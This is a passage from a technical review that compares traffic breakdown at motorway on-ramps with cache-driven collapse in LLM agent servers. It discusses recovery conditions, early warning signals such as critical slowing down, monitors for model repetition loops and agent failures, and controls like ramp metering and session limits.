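In the surge experiment, C was 1.09 million tokens and M was 1.66 million. The condition holds there as long as the server is working on fewer than about three quarters of the open sessions.

Adding GPUs that write replies increases M, so the cache becomes the first limit. Slower tools have the same effect because they lower f. Lu and colleagues simulated a server with one GPU for reading prompts and three for writing replies. The cache was the first limit at every tool speed they tried, even with an extra cache in main memory twice the size of the one on the GPU. When they made the tools 30 times slower, it was still the first limit with an extra cache ten times that size.

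Lu and colleagues compared a fuller version of the condition, which also accounts for processing speeds, with 36 simulated deployments. It flagged all 17 deployments in which the cache was the first limit, but also 8 of the 19 in which writing replies was the first limit. It was therefore correct for 28 of the 36 deployments (78%), and about a third of its warnings were false.

The formula's errors are false warnings, which do less harm to an operator than missed traps. But the test is easier than it looks, because Lu and colleagues took the model's processing demands from the same simulator that supplied the right answers. The score therefore shows that a short formula can stand in for a long simulation, but not how often the formula would be right about real servers.

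The few hardware results are consistent with it. On two older GPUs, one for each job, reply memory ran out first, and Lu and colleagues found no cache-driven trap in a fivefold surge. Four newer GPUs, three of them for writing replies, did collapse in such a surge.

### How far arrivals must fall

In the fluid model, a collapsed server recovers only if sessions arrive more slowly than it can complete them without help from its cache. Lu and colleagues tested this by simulating servers that had the same history up to the end of a ten-minute surge and differed only in the arrival rate afterwards.

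One server, which cached only on the GPU, became overloaded at 12 sessions a minute without any surge. In the surge tests, sessions first arrived at 6 a minute. After a surge of +300%, the server recovered in all three runs when arrivals dropped to 1.2 a minute and stayed trapped in overload in all three when they dropped to 2.4. Trapped servers of this kind completed between 2.4 and 3.7 sessions a minute, so the boundary for recovery is close to the model's prediction, though slightly lower.

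A server with an extra cache in main memory became overloaded at 16.5 sessions a minute. After a surge, it recovered in every run when arrivals fell to 3.3 a minute and in none when they returned to 8.25, the rate before the surge. At two rates in between, about 5.0 and 6.6 a minute, one run in three recovered. After a surge of +100%, both servers stayed healthy at every arrival rate tested, up to 90% of the overload rate. The outcome therefore depends on both how far the surge pushed the server and the load that follows, as expected if there is a tipping point.

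The simulations also revealed a weakness in the model, which assumes that the hit ratio depends only on the size of the working set relative to the cache. With a working set 1.6 to 1.7 times the size of the cache, the hit ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 in healthy runs but 0.26 to 0.37 in runs that had already collapsed. The cache itself has hysteresis, because the server must recompute discarded contexts before it can reuse them.

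A collapsed server therefore has a lower departure curve than a healthy one. Reducing the number of sessions to just below the original tipping point may not be enough for the server to recover, because it completes fewer sessions there than it did when the number was rising. The loops in Gordon Newell's 1962 traffic model are similar.

Huang and Liu approached the same boundary from measurements. If every call misses the cache, a session costs the server a fixed amount of work, S, and the backlog can shrink only if

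λ < 1/S

To find S, they switched the cache off and measured how processing time depends on the length of the conversation. Each call took 0.146 milliseconds per token, minus a small constant. The conversation averages about 21,600 tokens over the 25 calls of one of their sessions, so each call takes about 3.1 seconds and a whole session about 78 seconds. At that speed, the backlog can shrink only if fewer than 0.013 sessions arrive per second, or about one every 78 seconds. In their main experiment, 0.035 sessions arrived per second, nearly three times that rate.

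They checked this by collapsing the server and then lowering the arrival rate. The table shows how the remaining work changed, in seconds of server time.

| New sessions per second | Runs | Change in remaining work per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1 | Fell by about 900 |
| 0.010 | 3 | Between a fall of 67 and a rise of 132 |
| 0.014 | 2 | Rose by 604 and 663 |
| 0.018 | 1 | Rose |

The balance lies between 0.010 and 0.014 sessions per second, a range that includes the predicted 0.013. The prediction is less accurate away from that point. At 0.006 sessions per second, about 1,700 seconds of new work arrive each hour and the server can do 3,600, so the remaining work should have fallen by about 1,900 seconds an hour, twice the observed rate. Huang and Liu caution that these rates of change depend on which part of a run one uses to estimate them.

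The condition is necessary for recovery but not sufficient. Even where the remaining work was falling, the cache had not recovered by the end of the runs, most of which lasted two hours.

The drain condition corresponds to Kerner's minimum capacity, below which congestion cannot last. The server's maximum load in this set-up was about 0.05 sessions per second, almost four times the minimum. In Kerner and Klenov's example, the maximum is 1.4 times the minimum. A server running at half its maximum load can therefore be well inside its metastable range, whereas the example road would be safe at half its maximum.

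### Matching the two models term by term

| | On-ramp | Agent server |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Vehicles from the main road and the ramp | New sessions |
| Number inside | Vehicles in the slow zone | Open sessions, including those running tools |
| Departures as the number grows | Rise, fall, rise again | Rise, fall, level off |
| Good state | Small permanent cluster in free flow | Few open sessions, most calls served from the cache |
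| Critical disturbance | Extra vehicles needed to reach the tipping point | Extra sessions needed to reach the tipping point |
| Maximum capacity | Peak of the departure curve | Peak of the departure curve |
| Minimum capacity | Lowest departure rate beyond the peak | Departure rate after the cache has collapsed |
| Degraded state | Synchronized flow, which may settle or keep growing | Number of open sessions keeps growing |
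| Mean wait for a spontaneous breakdown | C exp(ΔΦ) | No formula that has passed a test |

The two systems match closely in the upper part of the table. Either system's departure curve could describe the other system up to the tipping point and somewhat beyond it. The systems differ in how they behave after the breakdown and in the role of chance.

### Congestion that settles and congestion that grows

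On the road, the departure rate rises again in dense traffic, so arrivals and departures balance at a third cluster size. Congestion can then last all morning without the cluster growing. The server's departure rate levels off below the arrival rate, so the number of open sessions keeps growing.

The contrast is weaker than it looks from the two curves. Kerner and Klenov note that the third balance exists only if the synchronized flow stays within a limited stretch upstream of the ramp. *Cellular automata approach to three-phase traffic theory* simulates Kerner's theory with simple rules for individual cars. In its simulations, this confinement is one of several possible outcomes, and in others the congestion keeps spreading upstream.

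A trapped server might also reach a steady number of open sessions if users abandoned some of them. In Huang and Liu's degraded runs, about 2.1 sessions arrived each minute and the server completed about one. If users abandoned sessions after two hours on average, the number of open sessions would level off at about 140, because users would then abandon the other 1.1 a minute. Neither the fluid model nor the experiments include abandonment. With it, the server's departure curve would rise again at high numbers of open sessions, as the road's does at high numbers of vehicles, although the additional departures would be failures for the users.

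### How much each system loses

A congested road keeps most of its capacity. The "capacity drop" is the difference between the flow that a bottleneck can carry in free flow and the flow that leaves the queue after a breakdown. Field studies report drops of 3% to 18%, according to *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Their own data come from drone footage of two busy road sections in Nanjing, China. On one section, the highest five-minute flow was 2,080 vehicles an hour per lane. In 11 other five-minute intervals on three mornings, the queue discharged at 1,756 to 1,984 vehicles an hour per lane, or 5% to 16% less. The highest flow came during a brief recovery just after a breakdown, so free flow might be able to carry more.

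*A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that capacity on a Japanese expressway fell 8%, from 1,396 to 1,283 vehicles an hour. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) lists published drops from 2% to 25%, as well as a 2020 study by Anderson and Davis that found no drop in several hundred days of data from California.

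The server loses far more of its throughput than the road does. Huang and Liu measured up to 1.27 calls a second with a working cache and 0.35 to 0.46 in the degraded state, a loss of 64% to 72%. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, trapped servers completed sessions at 20% to 31% of the arrival rate that would overload a healthy server.

The cause of the drop is weaker on roads than in servers. Han and colleagues attribute the drop on roads to drivers who hesitate for a few seconds before speeding up again, each leaving a gap in front that nobody fills. In the Nanjing data, 18% to 36% of vehicles hesitated this way in each interval. These gaps leave some of the road unused, but every vehicle still needs to pass only once, whereas a server that has lost its cache repeats earlier work at every call.

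This difference also makes the server's metastable range much wider, because the departure rate in the degraded state sets the lower end of the range. In Kerner and Klenov's example, the lowest departure rate is 28% below the peak. The drops measured on roads in the published studies are all smaller, which suggests that the metastable range on real roads is narrower than in the example. If Anderson and Davis are right that some bottlenecks have no capacity drop, those bottlenecks have no metastable range in this model either.

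### Nothing like a moving jam

Neither model contains a wide moving jam. Kerner and Klenov's model stops at the formation of synchronized flow, and the server has no equivalent of such a jam. A jam moves because each driver reacts to the car directly ahead, so a disturbance passes from one position on the road to the next. Sessions on a server have no positions. They share one cache, so a session that takes up space affects all the others at once.

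The closest parallel in AI serving is a disturbance that recurs over time. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a server without a prefix cache that always has more requests waiting than it can start. Each request takes up more memory as the model writes its reply. If the server admits a new request whenever it currently has room, it will run out of memory later as the replies grow. It then has to remove some requests and restart them.

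If all replies have the same length, the interruptions recur in a cycle. The requests synchronize, fill the memory together and finish together. The cycle can reduce throughput by up to half. An equilibrium without interruptions also exists, but it is unstable, and the system reaches the worst cycle from almost any starting point.

Mixing replies of different lengths can restore the smooth equilibrium. For two lengths and long prompts, the equilibrium is stable exactly when the lengths have no common divisor other than 1. Replies of 200 and 300 tokens therefore keep synchronizing, but replies of 200 and 301 do not. The cycle resembles stop-and-go traffic, in which a road also alternates between flowing and blocked. Unlike in traffic, any slight imbalance starts the cycle, without a critical disturbance, and nothing travels from place to place.

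### Predicting the wait on a server

A formula like T = C exp(ΔΦ) would be the most useful thing a server operator could take from traffic theory, since the operator could use it to calculate how long a server can safely run at a given load. But Huang and Liu's estimate of the risk was about ten times too high.

Large errors in estimates of the waiting time are likely because it grows exponentially with ΔΦ. An error of only 2.3 in ΔΦ changes the estimate by a factor of ten. In Kerner and Klenov's example, raising the flow rate by 9% changes ΔΦ by 1.5. A model can therefore describe the healthy state well and still be far off about how long it will last.

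In Kerner and Klenov's model, all vehicles in the cluster are alike, and the chance of a departure depends only on how many there are. On a server, it also depends on the ages and context lengths of the open sessions, which probably explains why burst size alone did not determine the outcome in Huang and Liu's runs.

Alvaro and colleagues model servers whose users resend requests. They track the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be sent again, and use these to compute the average time the system takes to move from one long-lived state to the other. The mathematics is the same as Kerner and Klenov's. A system with two long-lived states has a second characteristic rate close to zero, and the reciprocal of that rate is roughly the time the system stays in one state before random fluctuations move it to the other.

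Even this model closely matched detailed simulations only after Alvaro and colleagues changed the arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43 requests a second and the time limit from 9 to 10.54 seconds. In another example, with two servers in a row, the calculated time to settle was about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, which is too long to confirm by waiting.

For agent servers, a comparable model would have to track session lengths, session ages and cache contents. It would also have to allow for a trapped state that never ends. Alvaro and colleagues model a queue with a maximum length and prove that a full queue will eventually drain by chance. In the fluid model of an agent server, however, the longer the trap lasts, the more sessions pile up and the less likely a chance recovery becomes.

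## Why averaged measurements warn late

A breakdown can come as a surprise because the usual measurements average away the disturbance that causes it, or because they track a quantity that hardly changes until the collapse. Better measurements can help with both problems, but they help much less when the disturbance arises purely by chance, because the traffic or the server may then be just as healthy a minute before the breakdown as an hour before.

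### Waves shorter than the averaging interval

Many earlier studies used five-minute averages to measure how the chance of traffic breakdown rises with the flow rate. Kerner and colleagues point out that the waves that set off breakdowns usually last less than five minutes, so such averages rarely show them. Their study used one-minute records instead.

Suppose a wave lasts two minutes and carries 1,200 vehicles an hour more than the traffic around it, or 40 extra vehicles in total. A five-minute average rises by 480 vehicles an hour if the whole wave falls within one interval, but by only 240 in each of two intervals if the wave is split evenly between them. At 6,000 vehicles an hour, about 500 vehicles pass in five minutes. If they arrive independently, that count has a standard deviation of about 22, equivalent to 270 vehicles an hour. The rise from a split wave is therefore smaller than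 one standard deviation of ordinary traffic.

Averaging across lanes weakens the signal further, because flow and speed fluctuate mostly in the left lane. In Kerner and colleagues' simulation, the breakdown also started in that lane.

One-minute data could give several minutes' notice of a wave, since a wave moving at the speed of the lorries reaches the merge about seven minutes after it passes a detector 10 kilometres upstream. But the operator would also have to know which wave will cause a breakdown. On the A5 in April 1996, an alarm for every wave would have been wrong nearly every time.

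A moving jam approaching from downstream is a much better warning. A jam 5 km away, moving at 15 km/h, arrives in 20 minutes. According to Kerner's theory, it will cause a breakdown whenever the flow rate is above the minimum capacity. Induced breakdowns should therefore be easier to predict than spontaneous ones.

### What the usual server measurements leave out

Before the surge in Lu and colleagues' experiment, processor utilization, queue length and memory use all showed ample spare capacity. Operators commonly use these measures to decide when to add servers or limit the load. The readings were accurate, but they did not show how close the working set was to outgrowing the cache.

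Memory use is especially misleading. Lu and colleagues note that it can stay low while sessions waiting for tools accumulate, even though those sessions still need their place in the cache.

Huang and Liu observe that after a collapse, the processors stay busy and latency alarms go off, so operators may mistake the collapse for ordinary overload. The normal response to overload is to wait or limit new traffic, but neither reliably restores the cache. Huang and Liu recommend watching the hit ratio and the number of open sessions relative to the number the cache can hold.

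The hit ratio changes little at first. On Lu and colleagues' server, it slid from 0.95 to 0.80 before it dropped sharply. During that slide, the share of tokens that the server had to recompute rose from 5% to 20%. An operator who plots the miss ratio would see this workload quadruple before the sharp drop.

The size of the working set is a more direct measure. In the pair of runs that Huang and Liu tracked minute by minute, the working set outgrew the cache only in the run with a burst. An alarm triggered when the working set reached the cache size would have distinguished these two runs, but one pair is not enough to choose a threshold.

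Shorter averaging intervals also produce more false alarms. In the two SGLang runs where the hit ratio dipped only briefly, an alarm on one-minute values would have gone off even though no collapse followed.

Averaging over many servers also hides a collapse in one of them. Suppose that 20 servers each have a cache hit ratio of 0.95, and one of them falls to 0.11 and completes half as many calls as before. The average over all calls falls only to about 0.93. The operator would need to look at each server separately to notice the collapse.

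Even with the best of these measurements, an operator can tell how vulnerable a server is, or that a collapse has begun, but not when the next surge will arrive.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as they near the point where their present state ceases to exist. This is called critical slowing down. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2009 that it could give early warning of collapse in many kinds of system, without a detailed model of any of them.

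The on-ramp model of Kerner and Klenov shows how it works. In free flow, the slow zone beside the ramp holds about N₁ vehicles. If it briefly holds x more than that, departures exceed arrivals by about w′(N₁)x, where w′ is the slope of the departure curve. The excess therefore shrinks as

x(t) = x(0) exp(−t/τ), with τ = 1/w′(N₁)

The recovery time τ is how long the excess takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. As the flow rate rises towards the maximum capacity, N₁ moves up the departure curve towards the peak, where the slope is zero, so τ grows without limit.

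Vehicles join and leave the zone at irregular intervals, causing small disturbances. When recovery is slower, each disturbance lasts longer and more of them overlap, so the number of vehicles in the zone varies more. Its variance is approximately qτ, where q is the flow rate. Successive counts also become more alike. The correlation between two counts taken a time Δt apart is exp(−Δt/τ), which is the lag-1 autocorrelation when Δt is the interval between successive measurements. Researchers usually look for critical slowing down by checking for a rise in the variance, the lag-1 autocorrelation, or both.

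The table gives the results for Kerner and Klenov's example formula with 100 vehicles an hour joining from the ramp.

| Flow rate (vehicles an hour) | Recovery time | Variance of the number in the slow zone | Mean wait for a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 19.3 seconds | 11.8 | 113 minutes |
| 2,300 | 20.5 seconds | 13.1 | 44 minutes |
| 2,400 | 22.1 seconds | 14.8 | 21 minutes |

From the first row to the last, the recovery time rises by less than 3 seconds and the variance rises by a quarter, while the expected time until a breakdown falls by a factor of more than five.

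The wait changes so much faster than the recovery time because it depends exponentially on the barrier ΔΦ. Kerner and Klenov show that this barrier is proportional to the margin between the flow rate and the maximum capacity, raised to the power 3/2. Near the peak of the departure curve, the recovery time is proportional to one over the square root of the same margin. If the margin halves, the recovery time grows by 41%, while the barrier shrinks to 35% of its former height.

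Such a small rise in variance would also be hard to measure. At the highest flow rate in the table, the mean wait is 21 minutes. Even a perfect, continuous count of the vehicles in the zone over that time would give a variance estimate with a standard error of about 19%, only slightly less than the 25% rise.

The autocorrelation is no easier to use. It rises from 0.60 to 0.64 for counts taken ten seconds apart, and from 0.04 to 0.07 for counts taken a minute apart. The one-minute values are so low because nearly every disturbance has died out by the next count. Real detectors on the A5 report once a minute, so they would miss most of any slowing.

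Recovery becomes obviously slower only close to the maximum capacity of 2,883 vehicles an hour. In the model, the recovery time is 52 seconds at 2,800 vehicles an hour and about three minutes at 2,875. Traffic would seldom remain free long enough to reach those flow rates. Suppose the flow rate starts at 2,200 vehicles an hour and climbs by 100 every ten minutes. By a rough calculation, traffic has about a two-in-three chance of breaking down before the flow rate reaches 2,500, where the recovery time is still under 25 seconds.

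### Jumps caused by chance

Critical slowing down occurs in one kind of collapse, in which conditions change gradually until the good state disappears. Such a change in the available states is called a bifurcation. In the most common example, a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable state and a tipping point meet and vanish, as they do at the peak of the departure curve. According to *Early warning signals* (2013), a review for ecologists, the theory and most practical experience concern this case. The review adds that prediction may be impossible when chance drives the change.

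Spontaneous breakdowns in Kerner's metastable range happen by chance, and the recovery time may be almost normal when they do. This is even clearer when a surge hits a lightly loaded server, because the trigger comes from outside. In simulations of a system with two stable states, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016) found no consistent warning signals when strong, steady noise caused the jump between them, and predicted none before a single large shock.

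The repeated, rapid climate changes of the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events, may be a real example. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) examined a detailed ice-core record of these events and ruled out a bifurcation as the cause. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them, and that such events therefore have "very limited predictability".

Records of past collapses can make chance-driven jumps look more predictable than they are. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) describe a bias they had found earlier. Records selected because they end in a jump tend to show a pattern that resembles an early warning, even when chance alone caused the jump. Drake suggested using this pattern to forecast such jumps. Boettiger and Hastings replied by simulating a system that has only one stable state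 and so cannot jump to another. The same pattern appeared whenever the system drifted far from its usual value by chance.

Any study that looks back only at breakdowns or AI incidents runs the same risk. To test a warning signal on the A5, someone would have to count how often it also appeared on busy mornings when traffic stayed free.

Even a true bifurcation can occur without the usual warning signs. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) demonstrated this in fairly simple ecological models with more than one variable. Recovery slows only along one particular combination of the variables, so measurements that do not pick up that combination can look normal. On an agent server, that combination probably involves the number of open sessions and the contents of the cache more than processor utilization, but this is a guess. Slower recovery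 is also not the only proposed signal, since *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) proposes faster recovery as a warning.

### Drones with damaged propellers

The best case for critical slowing down in an engineered system comes from van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. They flew a small autonomous drone with four rotors 247 times, either with intact propeller blades or with pieces cut off to create 10% or 15% damage. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions.

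With 10% damage, the drone still followed its course almost as closely as an undamaged one, but the lag-1 autocorrelation of its rotor speeds had already risen. A reading from a damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone about 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is therefore real, but a single reading would often be misleading.

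The measurements also revealed weaknesses that nobody had built in. Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery sat towards the back, so those rotors had to work harder. A second drone, with more tolerant control software, could still hover with 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage.

Unlike the change in the traffic example, cutting a drone's blades weakens the controller's ability to correct small errors, and the autocorrelation reflects that weakness directly. Van Beers and colleagues detected that a drone had become less stable than before, but did not try to predict when it would lose control. Their method requires a record of healthy behaviour for comparison and does not show how far the drone is from the threshold.

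A server operator could use the same approach to detect gradual changes, such as conversations that grow longer over several weeks. While the cache works well, the recovery time is roughly the length of a session, which is nearly four minutes in Huang and Liu's main set-up. A monitor that counted open sessions once a minute could track this recovery, but 90 minutes of counting would leave a standard error of about 29% in the variance. A full day of counting at a steady load would reduce the error to about 7%. That may be enough to reveal a slow decline, but a day is far too long to anticipate a five-minute burst.

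### Beehives and the limits of a real signal

A warning signal can be present in data without being useful. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier proposal that temperature records could identify honey bee colonies at risk of collapse, in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

They first checked whether to expect a warning at all. In the mathematical models they examined, a colony shrinks as the forager death rate rises, then collapses when that rate reaches a critical value. The collapse is a bifurcation, though not a saddle-node one, and critical slowing down should precede it.

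All the indicators of slowing reached statistical significance in 10,000 days of simulated data, more than 27 years. Real colonies have seasons and may collapse within a year or two, so Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a single year. They concluded that detecting the slowing reliably requires longer and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have.

The expected trends appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they also occurred in colonies that survived, so they were a poor guide to which colonies would collapse. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still not well. An average that drifts before a collapse can therefore be more informative than the fluctuations around it.

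Hive temperature also depends on several things besides the colony's strength. Many measurements of AI systems have the same weakness. Response time, for instance, depends on the length of the request as well as the state of the server.

### Warnings before a language model starts to repeat itself

Language models sometimes fall into a loop, repeating the same words until they reach the length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors that read a model's output as it appears could raise an alarm before the loop began, in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*.

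Researchers usually judge such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUROC does not account for when a monitor detects a failure, but De Negri and colleagues' method, PREWARN, does. It marks the first token of the first loop, sets each monitor's threshold so that a chosen share of healthy responses triggers an alarm, and records whether the first alarm on a failing response comes before or after the mark.

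The dataset contains responses from three open models, ten for each of 3,630 prompts. The main monitors were linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations at each token. The table shows the results for the basic probe on each model, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of healthy responses.

| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | The same share for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
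|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes had nearly perfect AUROCs, but the one for Mistral usually raised its alarm too late. A trivial rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit did just as well, with an AUROC above 0.998 on every model. Its alarm came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop had begun.

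De Negri and colleagues also trained more elaborate probes, which need a second pass through part of the model. With these included, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama. Huang and Liu measured output speeds of 20 to 190 tokens a second for a model of similar size, so this lead is roughly one to twelve seconds. That is enough time for software to stop the response, but hardly enough for a person.

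Monitors that used only the text, or the model's confidence in each word, rarely warned in time. Repetition becomes visible only after the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only once it is copying that cycle. These monitors detect the failure itself, much as a server's latency alarm detects a collapse that has already begun.

The basic probes gave a first alarm before the loop in only 20% of cases for Llama and 12% for Mistral when prompts came from sources absent from the probes' training data. The probes may also be responding partly to length, since loops on Apertus and Llama tend to start after a healthy response would have ended.

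On Mistral, there may be little to detect until the loop begins. A loop could start by chance, since the models chose each token partly at random. But the experiment did not test what starts a loop, so there may instead have been a warning sign that the probes missed.

### Predicting that an agent will fail

An agent's task can go wrong many steps before it ends, which leaves more time to intervene. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch groups of cooperating agents and decide after every step whether to let them continue. They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made a failed run succeed.

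They collected about 2,300 runs on coding, mathematics and other tasks. Some failures occurred naturally, and they produced others by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue. On these runs and a separate benchmark, the small model scored up to 19.9% higher than much larger ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its estimates of the error's location were about three times as close.

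Although the title suggests foresight, the alarm is meant to come at the decisive error. Part of the training used pairs of records that differed by a single step. The correct answer was "continue" just before the error and "alarm" just after it, so the model learned not to warn sooner. An alarm at that point can still prevent damage, because other agents often accept a mistake and build on it. An early warning would need a sign that precedes the error, such as an agent losing track of the state of its surroundings.

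Simpler signals can also reveal a failing run well before it ends. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a three-agent system on 165 question-answering tasks. They recorded a warning when the agents repeated themselves, stopped finding new information or had a series of tool errors. Of the 67 runs that failed to produce a usable answer, 56 had at least one warning. On average, 58% of the tokens in those 56 runs came after the first warning.

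Warnings also appeared in 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer. Runs with a warning therefore failed about two times in three, compared with about one in eight for runs without a warning. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should prompt a change of approach but should not automatically stop a run.

The 58% figure measures how far the warning comes before the end of the run, but the run may have effectively failed long before it ended. An agent that repeats the same search until it reaches its step limit has often been stuck for some time before anyone could call the search repetitive. De Negri and colleagues make this criticism of PrefixGuard, another 2026 system for agents, which also measures how far an alarm comes before the end of a run. To find out how much real warning there was, someone would have to mark where each run went wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did.

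## Preventing a breakdown and recovering from one

An operator who cannot foresee a breakdown can still make one less likely, or act quickly once it has begun. Road authorities do both mainly by limiting how many vehicles enter. Limiting new sessions likewise helps prevent a breakdown in an agent server, but it rarely restores a server that has already broken down, because the server has already admitted the sessions that overfill its cache.

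### Limiting entry at on-ramps

A ramp meter is a traffic light on an on-ramp that lets vehicles onto the motorway a few at a time. Some meters follow a timetable, but most respond to detectors on the road. The best-known method, ALINEA, is designed to keep occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover a detector) below a set level just downstream of the merge. It admits fewer vehicles when occupancy rises.

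In Kerner's terms, a ramp meter lowers the flow through the merge, so it takes a larger disturbance to cause a breakdown. It also breaks up groups of merging cars, which makes the disturbances smaller.

In autumn 2000 Minnesota switched off about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St Paul, after its legislature ordered a study of whether they worked. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compares five weeks with the meters on and five weeks with them off. Without meters, motorways carried 9% less traffic overall and 14% less at peak times. Peak-period crashes rose by 26% after allowing for the season.

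The average driver gained little time from the meters. Without them, a typical nine-mile stretch took 2.5 minutes longer, but drivers no longer waited 2.3 minutes at the ramp. For the whole region, Cambridge Systematics estimated that the meters saved about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time a year and 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay. If meters prevent occasional breakdowns, journeys should become more predictable, although fewer crashes would have the same effect.

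*Ramp Metering Strategy Implementation* (Grzybowska, Wijayaratna and colleagues, 2021) reviews 15 real deployments. Journey times on the M6 near Birmingham fell by 13% in the morning peak, and capacity on a ring road in Amsterdam rose by 5%. In Melbourne, a coordinated version of ALINEA carried 4.7% more traffic in the morning peak and 8.4% more in the evening than meters on a timetable. The drawbacks include delays on the ramps and queues that spill onto local streets. Drivers on long journeys gain most, while short journeys may take longer. These figures come from project reports that emphasize successes, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

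If a merge discharges fewer vehicles once a queue has formed, delaying the queue helps under either theory, so none of this shows whether free flow is metastable.

### Acting after traffic has broken down

In *Control of spatiotemporal congested traffic patterns at highway bottlenecks*, Kerner (2007) argued that no controller can reliably preserve free flow, because breakdown happens by chance. His alternative, ANCONA, lets congestion begin and then cuts the ramp inflow to restore free flow. Until free flow returns, ANCONA is meant to keep speeds above about 60 km/h and stop the congestion from spreading upstream.

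The controller restricts the ramp when the average speed near the merge is below a preset value. *Driver Choice Compared to Controlled Diversion for a Freeway Double On-Ramp* (2008) simulates a variant that sends ramp traffic to the next ramp downstream instead of holding it.

Kerner had already simulated control of this kind in *Control of Spatial-Temporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*. The main road carried 1,945 vehicles an hour, and another 350 an hour arrived on the ramp. Once congested, the merge discharged only 2,060 vehicles an hour. Kerner then stopped ramp traffic at intervals whenever speeds at the merge fell below 85 km/h, with longer red phases if traffic 200 metres upstream was also slow. Letting in fewer ramp vehicles, about 243 an hour, raised the total discharge to 2,198 an hour.

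Clearing heavy congestion took much larger cuts. With 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 750 on the ramp, reducing the main-road flow to 1,150 cleared the congestion, but reducing it to 1,475 did not. Kerner considers ramp control more efficient, because cutting the ramp flow to 315 broke up the pattern of jams without any change to the main-road flow. To clear the merge completely, however, he also lowered the main-road flow to 1,650. The two cuts total 785 vehicles an hour, about the same as the cut needed on the main road alone. He tried only one such combination, so smaller cuts might also have worked.

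ALINEA's developers (Papamichail, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2007) called Kerner's claims about their method "utterly flawed" in *ALINEA maximises motorway throughput*, because his simulations placed the detector where it could not detect congestion. ALINEA has also run on real motorways since 1990, while Kerner's evidence for ANCONA comes from simulations. In *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, he argues that most studies of ramp metering are unreliable because their models lack metastable free flow, but this objection does not apply to measurements on real roads.

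The best support for acting after a breakdown comes from field experiments outside Kerner's group. *Increasing the capacity of an isolated merge by metering its on-ramp* used video to track how a merge loses capacity. A queue forms in the lane nearest the ramp, then spreads sideways as drivers change lanes to get around it. When strict metering reduced that queue, the higher outflow often returned. *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity* reports that metering can also delay the loss of capacity. Daganzo and colleagues had left open whether control could sustain the higher flow, and these experiments suggest it sometimes can.

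### Spreading traffic over a network

A city with several routes can also reduce the risk at each bottleneck by dividing traffic differently. Kerner (2010), in *Traffic Network Optimum Principle*, proposed choosing the division that makes a breakdown anywhere in the network least likely. He calls this the breakdown minimization principle. If P₁ to P_N are the chances of a breakdown at each of N bottlenecks in a given period, the quantity to minimize is

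P_net = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_N)

Two bottlenecks with a 5% risk each therefore give a network risk of just under 10%.

Kerner compared breakdown minimization with two older rules, due to John Wardrop, in a simulation of a short and a long route between the same two places. Each route had one on-ramp, where 1,000 vehicles an hour joined. When drivers chose routes so that both took equally long, traffic broke down at a total inflow of 4,340 vehicles an hour. When a planner minimized total travel time, it broke down at 5,710. With breakdown minimization, it broke down at 6,500, but more drivers had to take the longer route even when the shorter one was clear.

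The principle cannot help at a single bottleneck, where the risk of breakdown rises with the flow. For AI services, the equivalent of the principle would be to spread sessions over several servers so that none comes too close to its limit.

A service that does this has to keep each session in one place. Lu and colleagues simulated a system with two GPUs for processing prompts and six for generating replies. It could sustain 41 new sessions a minute when calls from the same session went to the same prompt-processing GPU. It could sustain only 29 when each call went to whichever GPU was least busy, because a session's context was often in the other GPU's cache. Vehicles have no equivalent of this cached context, so a driver can take either route without extra work.

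### Rescuing a collapsed server

Huang and Liu compared ways of restoring a server after it collapsed. They doubled arrivals for four minutes starting at minute 10, switched on a control at minute 20, and watched until minute 60. All versions received the same arrivals. The table includes only runs that were in the collapsed state when control began.

| Control | Runs that recovered | Minutes to recover | Later sessions completed |
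|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – | 0% |
| Limit on new sessions | 2 of 8 | 21–23 | 0–92% |
| Latency-driven limit, with suspension | 5 of 7 | 14–25 | 50–100% |
| Fixed session limit, with suspension | 7 of 7 | 6 or less | 100% |
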